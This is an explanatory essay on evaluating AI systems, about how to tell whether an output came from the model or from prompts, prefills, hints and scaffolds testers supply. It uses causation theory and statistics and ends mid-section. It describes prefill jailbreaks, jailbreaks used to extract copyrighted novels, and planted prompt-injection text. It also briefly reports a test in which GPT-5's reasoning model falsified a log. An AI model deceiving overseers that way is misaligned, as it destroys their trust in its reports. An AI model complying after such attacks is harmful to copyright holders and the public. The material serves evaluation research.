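# Who caused the output when evaluators supply part of the target behaviour

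## What testers supply and what a test result can show

Evaluators of AI systems often test for a particular output or behaviour, called the target, such as a passage from a copyrighted book, a successful break-in to a computer network, or instructions that the developer has trained the model to withhold. In many tests, the evaluator gives the model part of the target, or information that points to it, and then scores the response. There are usually good reasons to do this, but the output then comes from both the model and the evaluator, and the score does not separate their contributions.

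In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the first line of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model then produced nearly the whole 304-page novel. Its output scored 0.992 against the original, where 1 means a perfect match.

The second case concerns an agent, a model that runs commands and uses tools over many steps. OpenAI's system card (the safety report released with a model) for its February 2026 model GPT-5.3-Codex describes a simulated network in which one server runs a modified program. The agent has to notice this, find a copy of the program, work out how it functions and use a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models finished only when testers told them the memory addresses they needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex finished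 without being told.

In the third case, a tester asks a chatbot for something it normally refuses and writes the start of its reply, such as "Sure, here are the steps", for the chatbot to continue. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trace this attack to work from 2023 and cite later studies that found it effective against many models, both leading commercial models and those anyone can download.

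### How a language model continues a text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, either the most likely or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. In a conversation, markers separate the user's turns from the model's, but the model receives all of it as one sequence, and every token already there affects the next prediction, whoever wrote it.

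The probability of a whole continuation is therefore a product. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, define it, for a prompt *p* and a continuation of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, in this way:

P(*y* | *p*) = P(*y*₁ | *p*) × P(*y*₂ | *p*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *p*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the probability of the exact passage is only about 0.5%. So when a model assigns a high probability to a long and distinctive passage, the usual explanation is memorisation, meaning that the model holds information about that specific text from its training.

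When a tester supplies the beginning of a reply, those tokens are given, so their factors drop out of the formula's product, and every later factor depends on them. In an invented example, a chatbot opens its reply to a forbidden request with compliant words once in 1,000 replies, and after such an opening it delivers the harmful content nine times in ten. If it never produces that content without such an opening, the chatbot will deliver it about once in 1,100 requests. If a tester writes the opening, the same model will deliver it nine times in ten.

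That example assumes the tester types exactly the words the model would have used, in which case the computation is identical. In practice testers' wording differs from the model's own, which can affect how the model continues. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text (pretraining), then train it further to answer as an assistant (post-training). Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is roughly how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They found that post-trained models' entropy was three to four times lower on their own writing than on other text. Entropy rose when an inserted opening was on a different topic from the one the model was about to take up. The difference in entropy between a model's own writing and other text was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion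 parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same thing in behaviour, using harmless preferences. They took questions that Claude Opus 4.5 answers consistently, such as whether it prefers indie or blockbuster games, inserted reasoning that favoured the other answer, and let the model finish. In 48.6% of cases, its final answer moved away from the inserted position. So a supplied beginning changes the probability of what follows, often by a lot, but doesn't determine it.

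### Prefixes, prefills, hints and scaffolds

A prefix is the opening of a text, placed in the prompt for the model to continue, and the suffix is the next part, which the model has to produce. In the standard test for extraction, the reproduction of memorised training text in a model's output, researchers supply the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and check whether the model produces the other 50 word for word. This suits models that have had only pretraining, because they continue whatever they receive. A chatbot tends to reply instead, so in *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) preceded the prefix with an instruction to continue the text exactly as in the original work. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, and repeated requests to continue recovered 76.8% and 70.3% of the same *Harry Potter* novel. Claude 3.7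 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after a jailbreak, a prompt built to get round a developer's safeguards.

A prefill is text placed at the start of a model's reply, which the model then continues as if it had written that text itself. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends the technique for skipping preambles, enforcing a data format and keeping a role-play character consistent. Claude models from version 4.6 on no longer accept prefills, according to release notes by the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Anyone running a downloaded model can still prefill its reply with any text.

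Hints are information about how to reach the target, and they vary widely in how much they reveal. In April 2025, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on a simulated online retailer it had built, running the same break-in under three conditions. In the first, the model got only the goal and a login key. In the second, it also got a rough plan, and in the third, it got partial code for the solution. Both models succeeded with the code and failed in the other two conditions. The wording of a task can also contain a hint that is easy to overlook. CVE-Bench, a public set of web-application break-ins, has a "one-day" prompt that describes the vulnerability and a "zero-day" prompt that gives only a general description of the job, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which prompt the tester used.

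The scaffold is the software, tools and instructions that let a model act on a task. It can contribute a good deal to a result even when it contains none of the target behaviour and so looks neutral. Irregular, a security lab that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge. It also supplied some of the persistence in the results by restarting the agent whenever it stopped early, which often happened because the agent had given up or asked for hints.

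Some tests supply a motive. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put GPT-5's reasoning model in a scenario that pressured it to falsify a log. OpenAI reported that the model took the deceptive action 3.4% of the time when the instructions gave it a goal, such as keeping an aircraft in service, and 20.7% of the time when they called the goal its only measure of success.

Elicitation is any effort by testers to bring out the most a model can do, including prompting, scaffolds and further training. OpenAI also tested "helpful-only" versions of o3 and o4-mini, trained so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

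One reason testers supply part of the behaviour is that rare misconduct takes many runs to observe. If a model does something once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It takes much less testing to give the model a transcript in which the misconduct has already begun and see whether the model continues it, as in what Wang and colleagues call misalignment-continuation evaluations. Another reason is that hostile users will also supply material of their own. In planning its safeguards for GPT-5, OpenAI expected persistent probing to be the main way people would try to get dangerous biological content out of the model, and a test made up of single plain requests would miss that.

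The last reason is that failure is hard to interpret. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A model can have an ability but fail to display it because the prompt was unclear or a tool was missing. OpenAI therefore treats its own results as a lower bound on capability, since better prompting, longer runs or a different scaffold might improve performance.

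### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do when testers try to bring it out. A propensity is how often it does something over a stated range of inputs that nobody designed to bring it out. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) makes the same distinction between tests and recommends running both kinds on the same model. Two models may reproduce equally little training text under ordinary prompts. If one of them reproduces a lot under attack, its low rate under ordinary prompts is informative, because it could have reproduced more. A model that reproduces little even under attack may have nothing to reproduce.

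Capability and propensity also affect success on a task differently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the chance of success as always rising with capability, but as rising and then falling with a propensity. For example, a model choosing between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500 can choose wrongly by being too reckless or too cautious, and the suitable range of risk aversion lies in between. The paper treats a propensity as a hidden trait of the model, estimated from many such answers, whereas the definition above counts behaviour. In its experiments, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone.

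When testers give a model more help, short of giving the answer away, its capability score gets closer to what it can do. But the same help invalidates a propensity score, because the model is no longer responding to ordinary inputs.

Evaluators also need to report the range of inputs behind a propensity figure. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of the test environment across 23 models and measured the effect of each on unsanctioned behaviour. Six features were strategic, meaning they should matter to a system pursuing its own aims, and six were not. The two groups explained about equal amounts of the behaviour, which suggests that a rate can change between environments for reasons that have little to do with any aim.

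### Four questions that one result cannot settle

People who read a test result tend to want to know one of four things: whether the text or the ability is in the model, how much the model added to what it received, how often the behaviour would occur when the input neither asks for it nor contains part of it, or who is responsible for the output. People often use a single number to answer all four questions.

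Six tokens cannot contain the novel's 304 pages, so the text must have come from the model. The model also produced nearly all of the output, but it tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so Cooper and colleagues replaced its stop signal with the next chapter heading to make it continue. A standard test, in which the tester supplies 50 tokens and the model produces 50, can be equally good evidence of memorisation even though the tester supplies half the text. If a prompt includes a text and asks the model to repeat it, the model returns a perfect copy but has added nothing to it.

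None of this shows how often the model would recite the book to someone who had not typed its opening. Measuring that requires a different experiment, which could find a much lower rate or a similar one. In the models that Barmina and colleagues tested, ordinary sentences drew out far less training text than prefixes did, but generation from no prompt often drew out about as much.

For the network agent, the first question has to be answered separately for finding the addresses and for carrying out the attack. The earlier models could carry out the attack once they had the addresses but did not find the addresses themselves, so neither "solved" nor "failed" would describe their ability accurately. GPT-5.3-Codex found the addresses itself, so "solved" means more for that model. Its success is no evidence that it would attack a network when asked to do something else, because breaking in was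 its assigned task. OpenAI did not need such evidence to apply its "High" cybersecurity safeguards. It applied them because it could not rule out that the model had the ability, and an attacker would supply the intention.

A prefilled answer differs from the other cases because the words the tester supplies may contain no harmful information. "Sure, here are the steps" expresses agreement to answer but describes none of the steps, so the model has to supply them. If the steps are correct and specific, the model already had the knowledge and the refusal had been hiding it. If they are vague or wrong, the test shows that the refusal can be bypassed but very little about what the model knows. The success rate also doesn't apply to ordinary users, most of whom can't write the chatbot's half of the conversation.

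Responsibility depends on the other three answers, but none of them settles it. Cooper and colleagues argue that the case against a developer is stronger when simple prompts produce infringing text, and weaker when a user runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one such output. By that standard, the results of Ahmed and colleagues for one novel make a stronger case against the developer of Grok 3 than against the developer of GPT-4.1. Grok 3 needed only a plain instruction and some opening text, while GPT-4.1 complied only after 5,179 altered versions of the instruction and then produced 4% of the novel. Several courts are now hearing such disputes, and a court could reasonably treat the two outputs differently even though both models had memorised some of the text. Effort is a poor guide to responsibility in the prefill case, however, because writing five words into a reply takes little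 effort even when the person writing them knows exactly what they are for.

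## What it means for a prompt or a model to cause an output

The usual starting point is the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test relies on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if one thing had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces this view of causation to Hume's writing of 1748, though it became popular only after the philosopher David Lewis published a full theory in 1973.

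In the *Harry Potter* case, the output depended on both the prompt and the training. Llama 3.1 70B would have written something else without the novel's opening text in the prompt, and it could not have continued that text accurately without the novel in its training data. Phenylketonuria, a standard example in epidemiology, has the same structure. *Educational note* explains that the disease results from certain genes combined with a diet high in phenylalanine, and that each is necessary but neither is sufficient. It makes little sense to ask which of the two contributed more to one patient's illness, and *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) describes this as widely accepted for genes and environment in general.

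We can answer the question of what caused an output when it includes a contrast. Some philosophers hold that every causal claim has one, at least implicitly. In the encyclopedia's example, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. She fell ill because she stole the cake rather than leaving the shop empty-handed, not because she stole it rather than paying for it.

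An evaluator can look for the cause of an output by comparing it with another model's output on the same prompt, or with the same model's output on another prompt. Ahmed and colleagues' results allow both comparisons. The same plain instruction worked on Grok 3 but not on GPT-4.1, which complied only after a jailbreak. "The jailbreak caused GPT-4.1's output" and "GPT-4.1's training caused its output" are compatible, because the first is about a difference between prompts and the second is about a difference between models.

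The measured effect can also depend on which alternative is used for comparison. "Another prompt" could be an empty one, a polite request for the book or the opening of a different book. Another company's model differs in size, data and post-training, so a comparison with it can't isolate the effect of one training text. The same model retrained without that text would be a much better comparison, but few evaluators can afford the retraining.

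### Causes that only change the probability

The but-for test assumes that, without the event, the outcome would definitely have happened or definitely not. We can rarely say either about a model that samples its tokens at random. Lewis compared chances instead. On his account, an outcome depends on an event if the outcome's chance would have been much lower without the event. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to language models. With the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) held fixed, each prompt gives a probability distribution over output texts. A prompt's effect is then the change it makes to the probability of some property of the whole output, such as its topic. This suits evaluators because a target such as "working instructions" covers a huge number of texts.

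People may still want to know about a single run. Suppose a chatbot gave a user a harmful answer, and the user's message included the first words of that answer. Would the chatbot have given it without those words in the prompt? Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that the way to find out is to run the model on the changed prompt as many times as necessary, and that each result is something that might have happened.

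*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a stricter comparison, which holds the randomness of the original run fixed. The sampler adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The counterfactual run reuses these numbers with the new prompt. Suppose the original probabilities were 0.6 for token A and 0.4 for token B, and the sampler picked A. If the new prompt raises A to 0.7, the sampler is certain to pick A again, whereas a run with new random numbers would have a 30% chance of picking B. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) applies the same method to changes in the model itself.

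Beckers objects that this favours outputs close to the original, which can be useful for some purposes but not for finding changes that would have led to a different output. It also requires access to the sampler, which isn't available for the most popular commercial models. Rerunning is the better choice for most evaluations because the evaluator wants a rate, though it gives only a probability for the single harmful reply.

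### When either cause would have been enough

The but-for test has a more serious problem with backup causes. In overdetermination, two causes both operate, and either alone would be enough. Suppose a prompt contains a novel's title and first line, and the model would recite the opening chapter if given either one. Deleting only one of them changes nothing, so by the but-for test neither caused the recital, although deleting both would have prevented it.

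In pre-emption, one cause produces the effect, and another would have produced it if the first had not. In the encyclopedia's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle was. Suzy's throw clearly broke the bottle, but it fails the test, because without it Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

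Something similar can happen when a prompt contains a fact that the model already knows. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory. When either source would have been enough, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the prompt. When a known fact came with an unrelated passage, they attributed 92% of answers to memory, so they were not merely detecting that the prompt contained a passage. If the classifiers are right, the supplied passage usually pre-empts what the model knows. A tester who deleted the passage would see the same answer and could wrongly conclude that the passage had played no part.

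Halpern and Pearl's account of actual causation, set out in *Causes and Explanations*, handles both problems by looking for dependence under altered circumstances. It represents a situation as a set of variables with an equation for each one. For the bottle, Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's doesn't hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. To work out a counterfactual, one overrides the equation for one variable and recalculates the rest. As Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, restate the definition, a cause has to meet three conditions:

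1. The cause and the outcome both actually happened.
2. There is some setting of other variables under which the outcome disappears when the cause is changed. Under that setting, the outcome must still occur when the cause keeps its actual value, even if any of the remaining variables go back to their actual values too.
3. The cause has no superfluous parts.

Suzy's throw qualifies as a cause. If Billy does not throw, the bottle shatters only if Suzy does. Billy's throw fails the last part of condition 2, even though the bottle would depend on his throw in the same way if Suzy did not throw. Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle, and if the variable for that hit is set back to its actual value while Suzy does not throw, the bottle stays whole.

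This result depends on which variables the analyst includes. If the causal model has variables for the throws but none for the hits, Billy's throw also counts as a cause. Similarly, if a fact is both in the prompt and in the language model's memory, an analyst who records only its presence in each will treat the case as overdetermination. To identify pre-emption, the analyst needs evidence about what happened inside the network, such as the classifiers' results.

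The definition also has several versions. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) introduces a stricter one, in which the analyst may hold other variables only at their actual values. Under the original definition, the title and the first line in the overdetermined prompt are each a cause of the recital. Under the stricter one, the two together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is "right", and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. An evaluator who reports that part of a prompt "caused" an output should therefore name the definition they used.

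### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern extend this account from a yes-or-no verdict to a number. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values have to change before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others have to switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

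The same calculation works for a prompt. If a prompt contains three cues and any one of them would be enough to produce the output, two must be removed before the output depends on the third, so each cue has a degree of 1/3. If an output needs both a prefix and training on the text, k is 0 for both, so each has a degree of 1. The degrees need not add up to 1, because they are not shares. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) makes a similar moral argument that several actors are responsible for an output and that this does not dilute their responsibility.

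The degree of responsibility can give odd results in cases of pre-emption. Suzy alone broke the bottle, but she gets only 1/2 because the outcome would have depended on her throw only if Billy had not thrown. The number measures how close a cause was to being decisive, which is not quite the same as how much it contributed. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. This supports it as a description of human judgement, though people might judge language models differently.

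Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions an agent could have taken, both of which matter for moral responsibility. They define a separate degree of blame, which depends on what the agent knew or should have known. If ten marksmen fire and only one rifle holds live bullets, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0. If none of them knows which rifle it is, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. On this account, a user who pastes in a passage without knowing that it will trigger a harmful reply could have full responsibility and very little blame.

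### Dividing one output between a prefix and training

The definitions so far treat an output as something that either happens or doesn't. An evaluator usually has probabilities, and can learn more by varying the prompt and the training separately. The numbers in the following example are invented. Two versions of a model differ only in that one was trained on a particular text. The target is the sentence that follows the text's prefix, and an evaluator measures how often each version produces it with and without the prefix in the prompt.

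| | Trained on the text | Not trained on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix supplied | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| No prefix | 0.001 | 0 |

The 0.05 means a model can sometimes guess the sentence from the prefix. The 0.001 means the trained model occasionally produces it without help.

The prefix and the training each have a larger effect when the other is present. The prefix raises the probability by 0.60 − 0.001 = 0.599 in the trained model, but only by 0.05 − 0 = 0.05 in the version without the training. Training raises the probability by 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 when the prompt includes the prefix, and by 0.001 − 0 = 0.001 when it does not.

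If the two factors worked independently, their separate effects would add up to 0.051. The rest of the 0.60 is the interaction, the part that appears only when both factors are present. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* gives the formula epidemiologists use to calculate it, which here comes to 0.60 − 0.05 − 0.001 + 0 = 0.549, or 91.5% of the 0.60.

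The 0.549 can't be divided into percentages for "the prompt" and "the model" by asking how much of it would disappear without each factor. Without the prefix, 99.8% would disappear, and without the training, 91.7% would. These figures add up to 191.5% because each includes the whole interaction. The same problem arises in public health, where, as *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* explains, the shares of disease attributed to several exposures can total more than 100%.

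The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, avoids this. It adds the factors one at a time in every possible order, records how much each one contributes when it arrives, and averages the results. If the prefix comes first, it contributes 0.05 and the training then contributes 0.55. If the training comes first, it contributes 0.001 and the prefix then contributes 0.599. The averages are:

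- prefix: (0.05 + 0.599) / 2 = 0.3245, or about 0.32
- training: (0.001 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.2755, or about 0.28

The two shares add up to exactly 0.60. Each consists of the factor's separate effect plus half the interaction.

The prefix's slightly larger share reflects both the four measured probabilities and the evaluator's choice to halve the interaction. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) recounts the main defence of that choice, a proof that Shapley values are the only way of dividing a prediction among its inputs that satisfies a certain set of desirable properties, but somebody has to choose the properties. If the evaluator instead divided the 0.60 in proportion to the separate effects, the prefix would get about 0.59 and the training about 0.01, and no further runs of either model could show which division is correct.

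The Shapley value and the degree of responsibility can also differ for the same case. Suppose a model will recite a novel if the prompt contains either the novel's first line or both its title and its author's name. If a prompt contains all three, each cue has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, since removing one other cue makes it decisive. The Shapley value is 2/3 for the first line and 1/6 for each of the others. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) analyses a case with this structure and explains that the degree of responsibility is meant for comparisons across situations, while a Shapley-based value compares the participants within one.

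*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that the size of the interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the bottom-right cell of the table were 0.0001 instead of 0, a difference that a test of a few hundred runs would almost certainly miss. The prefix would then multiply the probability by 500 in the untrained model and by 600 in the trained one, so the two factors would be nearly independent on a multiplicative scale. The interaction would still be about 0.549 when measured by subtraction. Subtraction is usually more useful to an evaluator because it tracks how many extra outputs occur, but it is safest to publish all four probabilities. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* describes a similar layout for medical studies that lets readers see the separate and joint effects and calculate whichever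 measure they need.

### Finding which part of a prompt mattered

Evaluators can rarely retrain a model, but they can always change the prompt. The simplest way to test each part of the prompt is to delete it and measure how much the probability of the output falls, which is a form of but-for test. This leave-one-out method needs a separate run for every part. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are needed to approximate all the results together.

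Cohen-Wang and colleagues' program, ContextCite, uses random deletions instead. It works as follows:

1. Split the supplied text into parts, usually sentences.
2. Make a shortened version by deleting each part with a probability of one half, and repeat this to get, say, 32 versions.
3. For each version, calculate the probability that the model would produce the original output. The model does not have to write anything new.
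4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability (on a logarithmic scale) from which parts are present, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.
5. Use each part's weight as its score.

The penalty reflects a finding that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it is why so few deletions are enough. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica based on 98 sentences, 32 versions were enough to show that two sentences were mainly responsible. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid instructions in a prompt to take over the model's reply, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential part more than 95% of the time. An evaluator could use it to find the one sentence in a long scenario that sets off the target behaviour.

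Attribution scores can mislead, however, when cues are redundant or interact. Suppose a prompt has two cues, A and B, and either is enough to produce the output. The output then appears in every version of the prompt that keeps A and in half of those that drop it, so a plain linear fit (without the logarithmic scale or the penalty) gives A a weight of 0.5, and B gets the same. If the output instead needs both cues, it appears in half of the versions that keep A and in none that drop it, so the weights are again 0.5 each. The fit therefore can't distinguish interchangeable cues from cues that have no effect alone. Leave-one-out can, but it gives both cues a score of zero when either is enough.

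Prompts often contain redundant parts. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) lists repeated instructions, prompt templates and overlapping search results as typical sources, and finds that methods that measure the effect of removing one part fail structurally when a prompt contains such redundancy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few of the shortened prompts and checking whether the linear model predicts the results for them. Evaluators can also delete suspected duplicates together.

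Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text or leave text that nobody would write. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example, a passage reads "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the middle sentence removes the fact about Charlie's home, but it also makes "He" refer to John. Deletion is especially likely to cause such problems in prefixes. If an evaluator cuts words from the middle of a novel's opening, the model may stop reciting because the text no longer resembles the novel. The evaluator can then learn little from the fall in probability about how important the missing words were.

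Prefills need separate handling. When ContextCite scores one statement in a reply, it treats everything earlier in the reply as given. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that this can hide a statement's source. In the reply "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the first sentence, so deleting the birth year from the prompt may not affect the age's score. If a tester has written the start of a reply, that text has to be on the list of parts to delete, or the analysis will treat it as given and not measure its effect.

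The most serious limitation for this subject is that deleting text from a prompt does not remove what the model already knows. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained models further on a set of cybersecurity documents, then asked them questions accompanied by six passages, three from those documents and three from others. They adapted four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to label each passage as already known to the model or new to it. All four performed at about chance, with a best result of 52% correct. None of the methods was designed for this task, so a purpose-built one might do better. But the ranking of passages also changed considerably once a model had learned some of them. A low score can mean either that a passage was irrelevant or that it was relevant but the model already knew its contents.

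Prompt ablation compares the cells within one column of the two-by-two table. It can estimate the effect of 0.599 for a trained model, but not how much of that effect depends on the training.

All of these methods also start from a prompt that somebody chose, and none of them measures how often people send such a prompt. Suppose the trained model in the table receives a million requests, and one in 100 contains the prefix. It will produce the target about 6,000 times with the prefix and 990 times without it, so the prefix is present in 86% of the target outputs. If only one request in 100,000 contains the prefix, the model will produce the target about six times with it and 1,000 times without it. The prefix has the same effect on each request that contains it, but it is now present in fewer than 1% of the target outputs, so blocking it would prevent almost none of them.

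## Taking the supplied content out of the score

Before comparing prompts or models, an evaluator needs to know exactly what the model received. So the first step is to log the full input and score only what the model added to it.

### Logging the input

The prompt a tester types is often a small part of the input. The log should also include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), earlier turns, worked examples, retrieved documents, tool results, any prefill, and anything the testers or their software insert during a run. When Llama 3.1 70B recited *Harry Potter*, for example, the researchers supplied each new chapter heading, so the headings are not evidence of recall.

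The model's own earlier output needs a separate label from supplied content. When a model recites a novel, each page it produces serves as the prefix for the next, but nobody supplied those pages. If a tester corrects a mistake before asking for more, however, the correction is supplied content from then on, and later matches may depend on it.

Tool results matter most for chatbots that search the web. Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke* ("Chatbots reveal private phone numbers"), a 2026 reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a Reddit user who got calls for about a month from strangers looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith. Google's generative AI had reportedly misdirected them. A chatbot could produce such a number from memory, copy it from a page it has just retrieved, or invent one that happens to be real. Deleting the number from the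 training data would help only in the first case. An evaluator can't tell which case it is without a log of the retrieved pages.

Testers can also give away answers while preparing a test. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026), language models had to work out which variables in a network cause which others. Peer reviewers were concerned that the models might be recognising the networks or using leaked information. One possible leak was the variable descriptions written during preparation. The researchers gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, the complete context for each network and asked how much of the answer it revealed. They describe the result as an informed expert assessment, not an objective measurement. That seems right, but an audit like this takes little work and can find clues that a search for copied words would miss.

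### Scoring only what the model added

The simplest scoring rule is to search the model's continuation and ignore the prompt. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, followed this rule when they tested seven models for email addresses and phone numbers from the Enron corpus, a public collection of about half a million emails. But their program scanned the whole output, prompt included, whenever the output did not begin with its prompt. In two runs that they repeated with prefixes from real emails, this happened for 1.0% and 1.4% of outputs. These percentages matter because leakage rates are often about 1% too.

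A score should also exclude what the model made up. Makhlouf and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo-1.3B 5,000 times with sentences, including one that ended "please send an email to". An average run produced 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, but only 27 of them matched real addresses in the Enron data. Counting by format alone would have overstated the verified leakage by a factor of about 60.

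Searching for exact strings doesn't work when the model rewords what it received. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) offers a scheme for such cases. A model gets three facts about a user and writes a personalised reply, and each claim in the reply then goes into one of four categories. Suppose one fact is that the user works nights at a hospital:

- "You work nights" is grounded, because it restates a supplied fact.
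- "You sleep during the day" is a reasonable inference.
- "You are a nurse" is a stereotype, based on the workplace and not on this person.
- "You have two children" is a fabrication.

An evaluator could sort the steps of a solution or the details of a harmful answer in much the same way, and credit the model only with correct material that the input neither stated nor implied. The scheme prompts the model to sort its own claims, but self-monitoring misleads, according to the paper's subtitle, so someone else should do the sorting.

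### Measuring the overlap between prompt and target

A prompt can make a target easy to guess without containing all of it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measure how much of a target the prompt gives away:

overlap = length of the longest common substring of prompt and target / length of target

The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of characters that two strings share. Before comparing, the method converts everything to lower case and drops spaces and punctuation. For an email address, it discards the ending (such as ".com"), scores the parts before and after the @ separately, and averages the two scores, weighted by length. For a phone number, it compares only digits.

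For example, the prompt "name: Tova Brenwick, email:", which names an invented person, becomes "nametovabrenwickemail". The table shows the overlap for three addresses she might have.

| Target | Match before the @ | Match after the @ | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| tova.brenwick@gmail.com | 12 of 12 | 4 of 5 | 16/17 = 0.94 |
| brenwick.tova@gmail.com | 8 of 12 | 4 of 5 | 12/17 = 0.71 |
| tb1987@quillmoor.com | 1 of 6 | 2 of 9 | 3/15 = 0.20 |

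The four matching letters in "gmail" come from the word "email" in the prompt. This overlap may reflect a real effect of the prompt, since Luo and colleagues found that English templates mainly increased recoveries of Gmail addresses and suspect that "mail" makes the models favour that domain. The prompt supplies both of her names for the first and second addresses, but the second scores lower because the measure counts only one unbroken run. The third address has some overlap by coincidence.

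Luo and colleagues then count recoveries only among targets whose overlap with the prompt is below a chosen threshold, an approach they call cue-resistant memorisation. These recoveries are better evidence of memorisation because the prompt contained less of the answer.

### Recovering personal data from three multilingual models

Luo and colleagues tested models with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, all trained on mC4, a collection of web text in many languages. Because mC4 is public, they could check whether it contained a given email address or phone number. They collected about 49,000 sets of a name, an email address and a phone number in 32 languages.

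In the first test, they gave a model the 100 tokens that came before each item in the training text. A recovery counted only if the exact item appeared in the next 15 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model produced these results:

| | Recovered | Hit rate | Average overlap, recovered | Average overlap, not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |

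The hit rate was close to zero for email addresses with an overlap below 0.5. Nearly all the recovered phone numbers had high overlap, and the researchers found on reading the prompts that many already contained most of the digits, for instance in a fax number that differed by one or two digits. An 11-digit number that differs only in its last digit has an overlap of 10/11, or 0.91, and many of the languages in the study have averages very near that figure.

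In the second test, models received a person's name, sometimes with their phone number or email address, and had to produce the missing item. Across six templates, the largest model recovered 172 email addresses, 143 of them at Gmail. In those 143, the part before the @ had an average overlap of 0.95 with the prompt. The few phone numbers recovered were all in Russian, and the email address in the prompt contained the digits each time.

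The third test removed the cues. The prompts asked for a list of personal email addresses or phone numbers and named nobody, though the phone prompts ended with a country code. The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, none of which matched an item recovered in the other two tests. Luo and colleagues call this leakage negligible because the real items were less than 0.3% of what the model generated. But that percentage falls as the model writes more false numbers, even if it exposes just as many real ones. However, 2,074 real numbers at a rate of 0.28% implies roughly 740,000 generated numbers, and some of those would match real ones by chance.

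### Whether cues explain the leakage

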